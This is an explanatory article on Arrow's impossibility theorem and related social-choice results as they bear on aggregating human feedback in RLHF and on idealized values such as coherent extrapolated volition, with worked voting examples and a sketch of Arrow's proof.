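# Social choice impossibility results in AI alignment and whether they apply to idealized human values

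## Arrow's theorem, human feedback and idealized orderings

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one collective decision. Its modern form goes back to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. Arrow showed that when a group has three or more options to rank, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy every condition on a short list, though each looks mild on its own. Scholars still disagree about what follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), some agreed with the political scientist William Riker that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, while others concluded that Arrow's conditions were too demanding.

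AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. Arrow's theorem bears on it because developers train language models on the judgements of many people, who disagree with one another. Training combines their conflicting judgements into a single standard. Instead of using people's present judgements directly, some writers on alignment would aim an AI system at what people would want after learning more and thinking longer. This might resolve the conflicts, in which case Arrow's theorem would matter little, or many of them might remain.

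### How human feedback trains a language model

The best-known method for turning human judgements into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Raters read a prompt and two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a numerical score, to these comparisons. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which a rater prefers response y to response y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of y minus the score of y′. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of about 1.1 gives the higher-scoring response a 75% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. Finally, developers train the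 language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If the penalty is weak, a small difference in score can shift much of the probability from one response to another, so small errors in the scores can cause large changes in the model's behaviour.

The Bradley–Terry model gives all raters one shared set of scores, so it treats any disagreement between two raters as chance. That may be reasonable when both are trying to identify the correct answer to a sum, but it is a bad description of two people who want different things from a chatbot. Halpern and colleagues argue that in such cases fitting a reward model is no longer just statistical estimation. It also aggregates preferences, whether or not anyone intended it to. A small pool of raters sees a sparse selection of prompts and responses, and the fitted scores are then applied to prompts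 and responses that no rater saw, on behalf of users who were never in the pool.

### Three groups and a majority cycle

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to fast for a week. Response A declines and suggests seeing a doctor, response B gives instructions with many warnings, and response C gives the instructions plainly. The raters fall into three groups.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
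|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | B | C |
| 45% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

The 25% want a straight answer and would sooner have a refusal than a lecture. (The story is invented, and the letters could as well stand for policies or possible futures.)

In pairwise votes, A beats B with 55% (30 + 25), B beats C with 75% (30 + 45), and C beats A with 70% (45 + 25). Social choice theorists call this circular result a majority cycle, or a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. Every rater has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences do not form a consistent ranking. Whichever response a developer picks, at least 55% of the raters would have preferred the same alternative.

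Voting in rounds does not help, because whoever chooses the order of the votes can make any of the three options win. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if C faces A first, B wins.

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow began with the same pattern among three voters choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war. He then asked whether another procedure could avoid this problem with majority voting.

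### Arrow's theorem and its five conditions

Earlier writers had mostly examined voting methods one at a time. Arrow instead started with conditions that a method might have to meet, and asked which methods meet them all. He assumed a fixed set of alternatives and a fixed, finite list of people. Each person has an ordering of the alternatives, a ranking that is complete (for any two alternatives, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (someone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z). A profile is a list of orderings, one for each person. An aggregation rule is a function from profiles to collective rankings.

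An ordering doesn't include how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Arrow left this out deliberately because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If he was right, even a perfect measurement of how strong each person's preferences are would be useless to an aggregation rule, because nobody could say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's.

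The now-standard version of the theorem has five conditions.

*Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to give an answer for every logically possible profile. Three alternatives can be ordered in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so a rule for three people must handle 13³ = 2,197 profiles. Arrow imposed this condition because someone who has to pick a rule before finding out what people want needs one that works whatever they turn out to want.

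*Social ordering.* The collective ranking must be complete and transitive, which excludes cycles. Arrow at first defended this as part of rational choice. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow was applying a property of individuals to groups. Arrow later argued instead that a transitive ranking makes the group's choice independent of the path taken to reach it. The three agendas above, each with a different winner, are an example of the path dependence he wanted to avoid.

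*Unanimity*, or weak Pareto, requires the collective ranking to put x above y if everyone strictly prefers x to y. Arrow thought only someone who wanted to deny people what they want as a matter of policy would dispute this.

*Non-dictatorship* requires that there be no person whose strict preferences become the collective ones for every pair of alternatives in every profile the rule accepts. Someone who wins on every issue in one actual vote is not a dictator in this sense if they would lose in another possible profile.

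*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) requires that if each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the rule ranks x against y the same way in both. Suppose that the 45% of raters above come to prefer C to B, so that they now rank C, B, A. Nobody has changed how they rank A against C, so a rule that satisfies IIA must rank A against C as it did before. The name is a little misleading, because IIA compares two profiles over the same set of alternatives and does not address what happens when an alternative is removed.

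IIA has the weakest defence of the five conditions. Arrow illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the poll, arguing that voters' opinions of that candidate should not affect the choice among the survivors. But IIA is about what happens when preferences change, and nobody's preferences change in this example, so it is doubtful that the example supports the condition. Arrow later argued that nobody can observe preferences over unavailable options. The political scientist Gerry Mackie challenges this argument with the American presidential election of 2000. Ralph Nader was on the ballot and voters' opinions of him were as observable as any, yet IIA forbids using those opinions to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush. A more practical defence is that rules which violate IIA tend to reward voters who misstate their preferences. IIA is also convenient for RLHF, because it makes comparisons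 between two responses enough to rank them against each other.

Arrow proved that no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more alternatives. The proof shows that under any rule meeting the four conditions other than non-dictatorship, the group's ranking always follows one person's strict preferences. Pairwise majority voting satisfies every condition except social ordering, which fails for the raters above. Copying one chosen person's ordering satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship. With only two alternatives, majority voting satisfies all five.

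Arrow claimed that any rule meeting the other conditions fails for some profiles. He did not claim that cycles always occur, or that no disagreement can be sensibly resolved, and he noted that the problem could go away if someone could exclude the troublesome profiles in advance.

One response is to weaken the social ordering condition, so that strict collective preference must still be transitive but collective indifference need not be. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules this adds are oligarchies, in which some group of people prevails whenever its members all agree, and each member can veto any strict collective preference that runs against their own. If all the raters above belong to the oligarchy, they disagree about every pair, so somebody vetoes each verdict and A, B and C tie, which still gives the developer no basis for choosing among them. Other ways to avoid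 the impossibility require either fewer possible profiles or more information than orderings contain, and replacing present preferences with idealized ones could make a difference there.

### What people would want on reflection

In his 1950 paper, Arrow distinguished a person's tastes, which concern their own consumption, from their values, which include standards of fairness and everything else they think matters about a society. He considered the ordering by values to be the relevant one for social choice. He also remarked that deciding which preferences ought to count is itself a value judgement, and that a general theory must therefore include people's "values about values".

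The quotation site Quotewise attributes to Arrow a summary of an older view, which he called the idealist doctrine. On this view, each person has one ordering that governs everyday action and a truer one that would be relevant under ideal conditions. The idealists also assumed that everyone's truer ordering is the same. If they were right, social choice would be easy, because the collective ranking could be that shared ordering.

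The best-known version of this idea in AI alignment comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so in a plain sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition. Fred's volition is only a small step from his request, because he lacks only one fact.

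Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by acting on humankind's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which extrapolates much further from people's current wishes. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more and thought faster and better. It would also take account of the people they wish they were. For instance, Fred may want to kill Steve out of hatred but wish he hated nobody, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. The AI would also model people as having "grown up farther together", influencing one another along the way, because the views someone would reach alone in a padded cell are a poor guide to what humanity would decide.

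An idealization procedure is any such process, and a person's idealized ordering is the ranking they would hold at the end of it. The second term simplifies what Yudkowsky described. He expected extrapolation to yield a range of possible results for each person, which he called spread, and sometimes self-contradiction, which he called muddle. A badly muddled volition might not be transitive, in which case it would not be an ordering. Applying Arrow's framework to idealized orderings therefore assumes that idealization has gone well enough to give each person a single, transitive ordering.

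Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolated wishes would largely converge. People often disagree because some of them have the facts wrong, reason badly, or act on impulses they would disown, and extrapolation should remove those causes. He also thought that goodwill adds up across people but hatred does not, because feuding peoples direct their hatred at each other, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well. But he said the process would not force people's volitions to agree. He wrote that humanity might want nothing coherent, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He also admitted that extrapolated humanity might split 80% to 20%, with the majority voting to disenfranchise the minority, and he saw no way to rule this out without the programmers in effect taking over the world.

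CEV therefore already contains a sketchy aggregation rule. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%, so coherence is not a majority vote. Blocking an outcome would also take less agreement than bringing one about. By the time he finished the essay, he had downgraded these rules to provisional ones that an initial version of CEV might or might not include. They still rely on comparing how strongly different people want things, which Arrow refused to do.

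*A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2020) separates two tasks that Yudkowsky's formula combines. The first is learning what a given person would prefer to prefer, which Hoang treats as mostly a prediction problem. His example is someone who watches cat videos but wishes they preferred videos about mathematics. The second is combining the results, which is a social choice problem. Hoang imagines a "virtual democracy" in which a learned model of each person's better self votes on that person's behalf. He warns against ignoring the possibility that human preferences will never converge. He also names Arrow's theorem among the obstacles and advises against being too demanding about the properties of the aggregation.

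Hoang's separation helps explain why reflection cannot replace social choice unless it brings people into agreement. Suppose that after complete idealization, 30% of people still rank A, B, C, 45% rank B, C, A and 25% rank C, A, B. The majorities are 55%, 75% and 70%, as before, and they still form a cycle. The AI system must still bring about A, B or C, choose between them at random, or stand aside and leave people to sort things out. Standing aside is also an outcome, and some people, however wise, may rank it below other available outcomes. Any fixed way of getting from these orderings to what the system does is an aggregation rule, even if nobody designed it.

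Yudkowsky considered whether the system could avoid the problem by giving each person a separate wish. He argued that people's lives affect one another, so somebody would still have to write the rules for how those wishes interact, and any mistake in those rules would be permanent. A collective procedure could later decide to hand power to individuals, but a procedure that began with individual wishes could not later return that power to the collective.

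Partial agreement can be enough for an AI system that needs to make only a single choice. If every idealized ordering ranks the same alternative first, the system can choose it, however much the orderings differ on the rest. How far reflection would bring people into agreement is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky's reasons for hope are not evidence about it.

### Six questions to put to each result

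Arrow's theorem is one of several related impossibility results that rest on different assumptions. A result applies to idealized values if its assumptions still hold, and its conclusion still matters, when the inputs are idealized orderings. Six questions help to decide whether a result meets these conditions.

1. Are the inputs noisy samples or full orderings? Arrow's rules have each person's whole ranking to work with. RLHF has a scatter of comparisons pooled across raters, and pooling can lose information even when the comparisons are unlimited. If every pair among A, B and C splits evenly, half the raters may rank A, B, C and the other half the reverse, or half may rank B, C, A and the other half the reverse of that. A result that depends on sparse or pooled data may have no counterpart for idealized orderings that someone has worked out in full.

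2. Are the inputs reported or computed? A rater can misstate a preference to sway the outcome. Nobody fills in a ballot for their idealized self, so that route is closed, but everything now depends on the procedure that does the computing. Yudkowsky pointed out that a label guarantees nothing here: one could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that pictures Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of his leaves.

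3. Which profiles can occur? Arrow's theorem does not need the full unrestricted domain, since typical proofs get by with complete variety over some three alternatives. Narrower domains can escape it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the alternatives lie along a line, and everyone likes them less the further they are from a favourite in either direction, then majority voting among an odd number of people always yields an ordering. No such line exists for the raters above, because the alternative in the middle could never be anyone's last choice, and each of A, B and C is last for some group. People who had "grown up farther together" might have more similar orderings than today's raters do, which would narrow the domain.

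4. Is there one profile or many? IIA constrains what a rule does at one profile in light of what it does at another. A developer who reuses a rule across prompts and pools of raters does face many profiles. Humanity, one might think, has only a single set of idealized orderings. The economist Ian Little argued against Arrow that if tastes changed there would simply be a new collective ranking, with no need for it to resemble the old one. On the other hand, whoever has to choose the rule does not yet know which profile the idealization will produce.

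5. Is strength of preference known, and can anyone compare it between people? With pooled comparisons, the gap between two fitted scores depends on how lopsided the votes were. A lukewarm majority of 75% and a passionate one look the same. Idealization might reveal how much each person cares relative to their own other concerns, but that does not put different people on one scale. Hoang observes that a score of 5 from John may not mean what a score of 5 from Jane means. In the standard theory of utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the zero point and the unit of each person's scale are arbitrary.

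6. Must the output be a ranking, a choice, a lottery or a function of restricted form? Arrow's theorem is about complete rankings. A reward model ranks responses by score, but only in ways that its particular form allows. A language model assigns probabilities to responses, which makes its output a lottery. CEV might need only one choice, or a short list of futures to prevent, with the rest left open. A developer who needs just one response for the raters above could pick B, on the ground that B's only defeat, 55% to 45% against A, is the narrowest of the three, and would not have to pretend that the group ranks B above A. That sidesteps Arrow's requirement of a collective ordering, though choices and lotteries have impossibility theorems of their own.

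## Arrow's theorem applied to a panel of raters

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, was among the first to apply Arrow's theorem explicitly to RLHF. Critics had already pointed out that the raters AI companies hire do not resemble the companies' users. Mishra assumed that a developer had a perfectly representative panel and asked whether the panel could train a model by a process that treats every rater alike.

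In Mishra's set-up, raters rank trajectory segments, which are sequences of prompts and the model's responses to them. Each rater has a private reward function that scores each step of a segment, and prefers the segment with the higher total. So each rater has a complete and transitive ranking, as Arrow's framework requires. A segment can be a single exchange, so the three responses to the question about fasting fit the set-up. Real raters mostly compare responses two at a time, so Mishra gives the developer more information than RLHF usually collects. The argument still holds, because if no rule can meet Arrow's conditions using the full rankings, no rule can meet them using only part of the rankings.

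Mishra lists unanimity, independence of irrelevant alternatives, transitivity and non-dictatorship, takes unrestricted domain for granted, and concludes that any rule meeting the other conditions gives all the authority to one rater. Mishra adds in a footnote that non-dictatorship is a weak condition, because a rule that let two raters out of a thousand decide everything would satisfy it and still be undemocratic. Mishra thinks real democracy requires equal weight for every rater. That condition is stronger than non-dictatorship, so Arrow's theorem rules it out too.

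### Mishra's example and conclusions

Mishra uses the same profile as the table above, with three trajectory segments in place of the responses, to show that voting rules can disagree. Mishra writes that plurality voting picks A and majority rule "in a ranked choice" picks B, but the counts give the opposite result. Plurality voting picks B, which has the most first places (45%). Ranked-choice majority most likely means an instant run-off, which drops the option with the fewest first places and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. C drops out, its 25% goes to A, and A beats B by 55% to 45%. If Mishra meant pairwise majority voting instead, there is no winner, because the majorities form a cycle.

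The point of the example holds despite the slip. Two respectable rules pick different responses from the same votes, so if two developers had identical panels, one developer's chatbot could refuse to discuss fasting while the other's gives instructions with many warnings.

A larger problem is that Mishra summarizes the theorem as showing that there is "no unique voting rule" for training AI democratically. Arrow proved that no rule meets all of his conditions. If several rules did, a developer could reasonably pick any of them. Nor does the theorem imply that reasonable conditions can never single out one rule. *Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann 2018) notes that theorists have long had characterizations of simple majority rule and of scoring rules, which are lists of conditions that only those rules satisfy. With three or more alternatives, such lists cannot include all of Arrow's conditions, but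 they can include other attractive ones.

Mishra's first policy conclusion is that developers should publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model to its users and auditors. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 did not mention a voting rule. Mishra would prefer all developers to agree on a single rule, but admits it is not obvious how they could. Both recommendations are sensible, and the example supports them without Arrow's theorem, since disclosure is worthwhile whenever different rules give different results. The second conclusion, that developers should build models for particular groups of users and give up on a universally aligned one, rests mainly on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which needs separate treatment.

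Later work states the connection to RLHF more precisely. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a reward model fitted to several raters must give up at least one of the classical conditions, and that developers usually leave the choice implicit. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) try to make it explicit. They design loss functions, the formulas that measure how badly a reward model fits the raters' comparisons, to approximate different voting rules. One is the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. For the raters above it produces a three-way tie, because each response wins once. Another is the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgements. For the same raters it picks B, C, A, which agrees with 190 of every 300.

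### The proof by decisive groups

The proof of Arrow's theorem is short enough to give in full, and its steps show what a developer would have to change to avoid the impossibility result. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) uses a helpful starting point, which is that under IIA an aggregation rule splits into separate functions, one for each pair of alternatives.

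A group of people is *decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group strictly prefers x to y, regardless of everyone else's preferences. The group is *weakly decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group strictly prefers x to y and everyone outside it strictly prefers y to x. Suppose a rule satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, unanimity and IIA.

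The first half of the proof shows that a group which is weakly decisive for even one pair is decisive for every pair. Let group G be weakly decisive for x over y, and let z be any third alternative. Suppose everyone in G ranks x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z but may rank x against z in any way. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule produces a collective ranking for this profile. That ranking puts x above y because G is weakly decisive, and y above z by unanimity, so it puts x above z by transitivity. Only the members of G had to prefer x to z. By IIA, the collective ranking of x against z depends only on how each person ranks those two, so G is decisive for x over z.

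A similar profile shows that G is decisive for z over y. Everyone in G ranks z above x and x above y, while everyone else ranks both z and y above x, in either order. Unanimity puts z above x in the collective ranking and weak decisiveness puts x above y, so transitivity puts z above y. Repeating these two steps with the alternatives in different roles shows that G is decisive for every pair.

The second half of the proof shrinks the decisive group, using the profile in the table. Suppose the 30% who rank A, B, C and the 45% who rank B, C, A together form a decisive group. All of them prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. It must also rank A against C.

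Suppose it puts A above C. Only the 30% prefer A to C, so they have prevailed against everyone else. By IIA, they would prevail in any profile with the same division over A and C, which makes them weakly decisive for A over C. By the first half of the proof, they are then decisive for every pair.

Suppose instead that C ranks at least as high as A. Since B ranks above C, B must also rank above A. Only the 45% prefer B to A, so by the same reasoning they are decisive for every pair.

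Either way, a smaller group has all the power that the combined 75% had. The same argument works for other percentages because any decisive group with at least two members can be divided in two, and unrestricted domain allows one part to rank A, B, C, the other part B, C, A, and everybody outside the group C, A, B. Unanimity makes the whole panel decisive, so the divisions can start there. With 40 raters, at most 39 divisions lead to a single person who is decisive for every pair, and that person is a dictator.

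Unrestricted domain allows this proof to use invented profiles, even if no rater has ever held the preferences in them. IIA then extends the collective ranking of a pair in an invented profile to every profile with the same individual preferences over that pair. Without IIA, the collective ranking of A above C would be established only for one unusual panel and would not show who holds power in general. The shrinking step also needs the collective ranking to be complete, because it assumes that if A is not above C, then C is at least level with A.

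Livson and Prokopenko instead assume every condition except transitivity and prove that some profile must then produce a cycle through all the alternatives. If only three of 50 responses formed a cycle, it might be harmless, since a fourth response could still beat everything. But when the cycle includes all 50, there is no best response and no ranking of any kind.

### Samples of people and prompts

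Mishra assumes that the developer has every rater's ranking of everything, but a real developer has only some people's judgements about some prompts. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves versions of Arrow's theorem for this situation. In Qiu's model, everyone in a large population has a strict ranking of N possible outcomes on each of many issues, which can be thought of as prompts. The mechanism receives a random sample of these rankings, each from one person on one issue, and must use it to produce a collective ranking for every issue. The possible outputs may be limited to a *candidate space*, such as the combinations of rankings that a language model can realize.

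Because the sample is random, Qiu restates Arrow's conditions so that they must hold with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows.

- *Probabilistic Pareto efficiency.* Take two permitted outputs that are identical except that they rank outcomes c and c′ in opposite orders on one issue. If the whole population prefers c to c′, the mechanism does not choose the output with c′ above c.
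- *Weak probabilistic IIA.* Suppose every output is permitted, and two populations differ only in their preferences on one issue. If the same share of each population prefers c to c′ on that issue, the mechanism ranks c against c′ the same way for both.
- *Weak probabilistic convergence.* Suppose again that every output is permitted. Unless the population splits exactly evenly between c and c′, the mechanism settles on one order for them.

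Qiu's set-up needs no separate condition against dictators because the mechanism does not distinguish between people. If a group with less than half the population could always dictate, another group of the same size could as well, and the two could want opposite things. The set-up therefore already includes the equal weighting that Mishra wanted.

With three or more outcomes and every output permitted, no mechanism satisfies all three conditions for every population. Qiu proves this by reducing the problem to Arrow's. He divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks and gives everyone in a block the same rankings, so each block acts as a single voter and no pair of outcomes can tie. Convergence ensures that the output is almost certain when the sample is large enough, and Arrow's theorem applies to the result. More data cannot help, because the contradiction appears in the limit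 of unlimited data.

Another theorem covers restricted candidate spaces. Qiu calls the order "c above c′" *privileged* if every permitted output with c′ above c remains permitted when the two trade places. In this theorem, IIA and convergence apply only to pairs that are privileged in both directions, and the impossibility returns whenever privileged orders on some issue form a loop through three or more outcomes. Such a loop exists if a model can adopt any ranking of A, B and C on the fasting prompt, regardless of what it does elsewhere. A consistency rule can remove the loop. In one of Qiu's examples, a jury may not punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one, and for the smaller burglary that rule by itself privileges only the orders that favour leniency. For every loop-free pattern, Qiu constructs at least one candidate space in which some mechanism meets all the conditions,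 but it is an open question whether every loop-free space allows such a mechanism.

Qiu's results for issues with two outcomes are more encouraging. Given enough data, a mechanism that picks the permitted output agreeing with the most sampled judgements will come close to the best possible agreement with the population. Qiu counts the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF as a case of this kind, but comparisons among three responses to one prompt are connected. Suppose we treat A against B, B against C and A against C as separate issues, and permit only consistent rankings as outputs. For the raters above, the output with the most agreement is the Kemeny ranking B, C, A. It puts B above A, although 55% prefer A to B, because the majorities on the other two pairs are larger. The mechanism avoids a contradiction by violating IIA.

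### Giving up independence

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) recommend violating IIA on purpose. They take the literature since Arrow to show that a rule working only from rankings must let preferences about other alternatives affect how it ranks A against B, or else it will have a dictator, an oligarchy or people with vetoes. They add that a similar impossibility holds for rules that pick only a winner, so a developer cannot avoid the problem just by not ranking the losers.

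Because the instant run-off gives up IIA, a change in support for one option can change which of the other two wins. With the original panel, A wins. Suppose that 10% of the panel, a third of those who ranked A, B, C, decide that the plain instructions are best and now rank C, A, B. First places are now 20% for A, 45% for B and 35% for C. A drops out, its votes go to B, and B beats C by 65% to 35%. B has replaced A as the winner only because C, which still lost, gained support. Nobody has changed their mind about A against B, and 55% of the panel still prefer A.

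There is a reason to let the group's ranking of A and B depend on where raters place C, though some people will find this intolerable. A rater's placement of C gives information about the rest of their ranking, and a rule that ignores it discards that information. Arrow's own defence of IIA was thin, so IIA is the natural condition to give up.

Sacrificing it still leaves a developer with many rules to choose from. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three rules pick three different winners. The rankings are as follows: four voters rank A, B, C; four rank A, C, B; nine rank B, C, A; four rank C, A, B; and two rank C, B, A. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. An instant run-off eliminates C and then elects A over B by 12 votes to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, and a method called ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority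 in it, A's 12 to 11 over B, and puts B first. Conitzer and colleagues recommend that developers weigh each method's advantages and drawbacks for the task at hand, and they treat the choice of whose rankings to collect as part of the same problem. They accept Arrow's theorem but deny that it makes principled aggregation hopeless.

### Ranking only what people agree on

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, respond to Arrow's theorem differently. They accept that society has no complete ranking of everything an AI system might do, but point out that people agree about many of the most important choices, such as whether to save lives. These points of agreement form a partial ordering, which might rank A above both B and C but leave B and C unranked against each other. An AI system is socially aligned, in their sense, if its choices never contradict this ordering. They would also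 allow "near-universal agreement" to count, so that a few dissenters could not leave every option unranked. CEV is similar in that it is meant to act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere.

Dropping completeness blocks the proof above. In the shrinking step, the collective ranking could now leave A and C unranked relative to each other, and then neither the 30% nor the 45% would gain the power to decide alone. But the economist John Weymark proved in 1984 that if a rule satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity and IIA, and its collective rankings are transitive but may be incomplete, then it has an oligarchy, meaning a smallest decisive group whose members can each veto any collective preference. Eisermann reports and extends this result.

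When two decisive groups overlap, the people who belong to both also form a decisive group. Suppose G and H are decisive, everyone in G ranks x above y, and everyone in H ranks y above z. The collective ranking must then put x above z, although only the people in both groups had to prefer x to z. By IIA, those people are decisive for x over z, and the first half of Arrow's proof extends their power to every pair. Repeating this argument leads to one smallest decisive group, which lies inside all the others. Each of its members has a veto, because any set of people who could overrule a member would be decisive and would therefore have to include that member.

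Gibbard's oligarchies, which arise when collective indifference need not be transitive, are closely related. In them, a veto produces a tie between two alternatives, whereas here it leaves them unranked. Eisermann thinks it is more honest to leave the alternatives unranked, which makes no claim about how they compare, than to call them equally good.

Korinek and Balwit's stricter version, which requires universal agreement, is one of the rules that the theorem allows. Eisermann calls it the Pareto rule, and its oligarchy includes everyone. No oligarchy is fairer, but the rule is close to useless when people disagree. The raters above disagree about every pair, so their partial ordering is empty. In a population of eight billion, one person's disagreement is enough to remove a comparison. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, and under this rule a new member can never add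 a comparison to the ordering.

Requiring only near-universal agreement avoids the vetoes, but the theorem implies that some other condition must then fail, and here transitivity fails. Suppose the threshold is 99%. Let 98% of people rank A, B, C, let 1% rank B, C, A, and let 1% rank C, A, B. Then 99% prefer A to B and 99% prefer B to C, but only 98% prefer A to C, so the comparisons that pass the threshold do not form even a partial ordering. Adding A above C because it follows from the other two comparisons would make the ranking of A against C depend on opinions about B, which violates IIA.

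With enough alternatives, even a cycle can pass the threshold. Suppose 100 equal groups of people rank alternatives numbered 1 to 100. Each group starts at a different number and ranks the rest in order from there, returning to 1 after 100. Then 99% of people prefer 1 to 2, 99% prefer 2 to 3, and so on, up to 100 over 1. This cannot happen with fewer than 100 alternatives at a 99% threshold, because everyone must reject at least one link in any cycle and at most 1% of people can reject each link. Korinek and Balwit's proposal is therefore safe from cycles for short lists of policies, but less safe for a language model's responses, which are practically unlimited in number.

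An AI system must also act when the ordering has a gap. Korinek and Balwit say that in some of these cases, people may agree that the system's operator should be free to choose. They leave the other cases to governance, which would settle the conflict and establish a norm. Whatever body does that will need its own aggregation rule.

### Reflective people and incomplete values

Arrow's theorem also applies to raters who know all the relevant facts and have thought for a thousand years, because its proof doesn't depend on why people hold their orderings. Any rule for combining these idealized orderings that satisfies the other four conditions has a dictator. Idealization could still help indirectly if reflection made some of the profiles used in the proof impossible, if the rule only ever had to handle one profile of idealized orderings, or if reflective people's values turned out not to be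 complete orderings.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to take incomplete values seriously. It criticizes representing a person's values by a single utility or reward function, which assumes that the person can compare any two outcomes. Some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Someone might compare a future full of scientific discovery with one that preserves most of the world's wilderness, and conclude after long thought that neither is at least as good as the other. This differs from indifference, because if the two futures were tied, one more protected forest would make the second better, whereas this person might still be unable to rank them. The paper suggests alternatives that include partial orderings and utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers.

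Extrapolation could produce gaps in another way. Yudkowsky expected a person's volition to spread over a range of possible results. A cautious rule would rank x above y for that person only if x ranks above y in every possible result. This is the Pareto rule again, applied to one person's possible future selves, and it gives a partial ordering.

Arrow's theorem does not cover people with incomplete preferences, as *Graph Aggregation* (2016) states explicitly. Eisermann's extension of Weymark's theorem does, because it allows gaps in individual rankings as well as in the collective one. He found that every rule that satisfies unanimity and IIA for people with complete orderings extends in exactly one way to people with incomplete ones, so letting individuals be undecided creates no new rules. (His unanimity condition is a slight variant, which requires the group to rank x at least as high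 as y if everyone does.) The oligarchy therefore remains, and if any of its members cannot compare x with y, that pair is also unranked in the collective ordering.

Reflection could shrink the collective ordering even if it leaves nobody in disagreement. Under the Pareto rule, a person who comes to see two futures as incomparable removes that comparison from the ordering, just as a person who comes to oppose the majority does. Learning more will therefore reduce the gaps caused by indecision if it mostly resolves people's doubts, but it will add gaps if it mostly shows people that their values have no common measure.

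A rule that satisfies unanimity and IIA can avoid dictatorship by leaving gaps in the collective ranking, but not if the ranking must always have a best alternative for an AI system to choose. *Graph Aggregation* describes the theorem behind this limit, a 2009 variant of Arrow's theorem by Pini and colleagues. It covers orderings that may be incomplete but must have a maximum, an alternative at least as good as all the others, or a minimum. In the proof, this requirement takes the place of Arrow's completeness requirement.

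## Whether Arrow's theorem applies to one fixed set of idealized orderings

The proof of Arrow's theorem considers several hypothetical profiles (sets of individual orderings) and uses independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) to infer the collective ranking of a pair in one profile from its ranking in another. An AI system that acted on humanity's idealized values would have only one profile, the one that idealization produced. With no second profile for comparison, every collective ranking satisfies IIA, so the proof cannot be carried out.

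Suppose the only profile that will ever matter is the one in the earlier table, where 30% of raters rank the options A, B, C, 45% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The raters are not unanimous about any pair, so all 13 possible collective rankings satisfy unanimity. Three of the 13 are the raters' own rankings, and choosing one of those would make the people who hold it dictators in Arrow's sense. The other ten satisfy all of Arrow's conditions.

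Dictatorship loses most of its meaning when the orderings are fixed. The Borda count gives B 120 points per 100 raters, C 95 and A 85, so each of the 45% who rank them B, C, A gets their way on every pair, as a dictator would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Aanund Hylland's remark that this is not necessarily wrong, because the process can be democratic and one person may happen to be on the winning side every time. Among eight billion people, somebody probably holds whatever ranking of three alternatives a rule produces.

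### Welfare functions for given tastes

The objection goes back to Little's (1952) *Social Choice and Individual Values*, an early discussion of Arrow's book of the same title. Little wrote that a change of tastes brings "a new world and a new order", which need not correspond to the old. Other economists took this to support an older approach to social welfare, due to Abram Bergson (1938) and Paul Samuelson (1947). Their welfare function takes people's tastes as given and assigns a number to every possible distribution of goods, with higher numbers for better distributions. In 1967 Samuelson pointed out that three people can order three alternatives in 2,197 combinations, and that Bergson needed only one of these, though it could be any of them.

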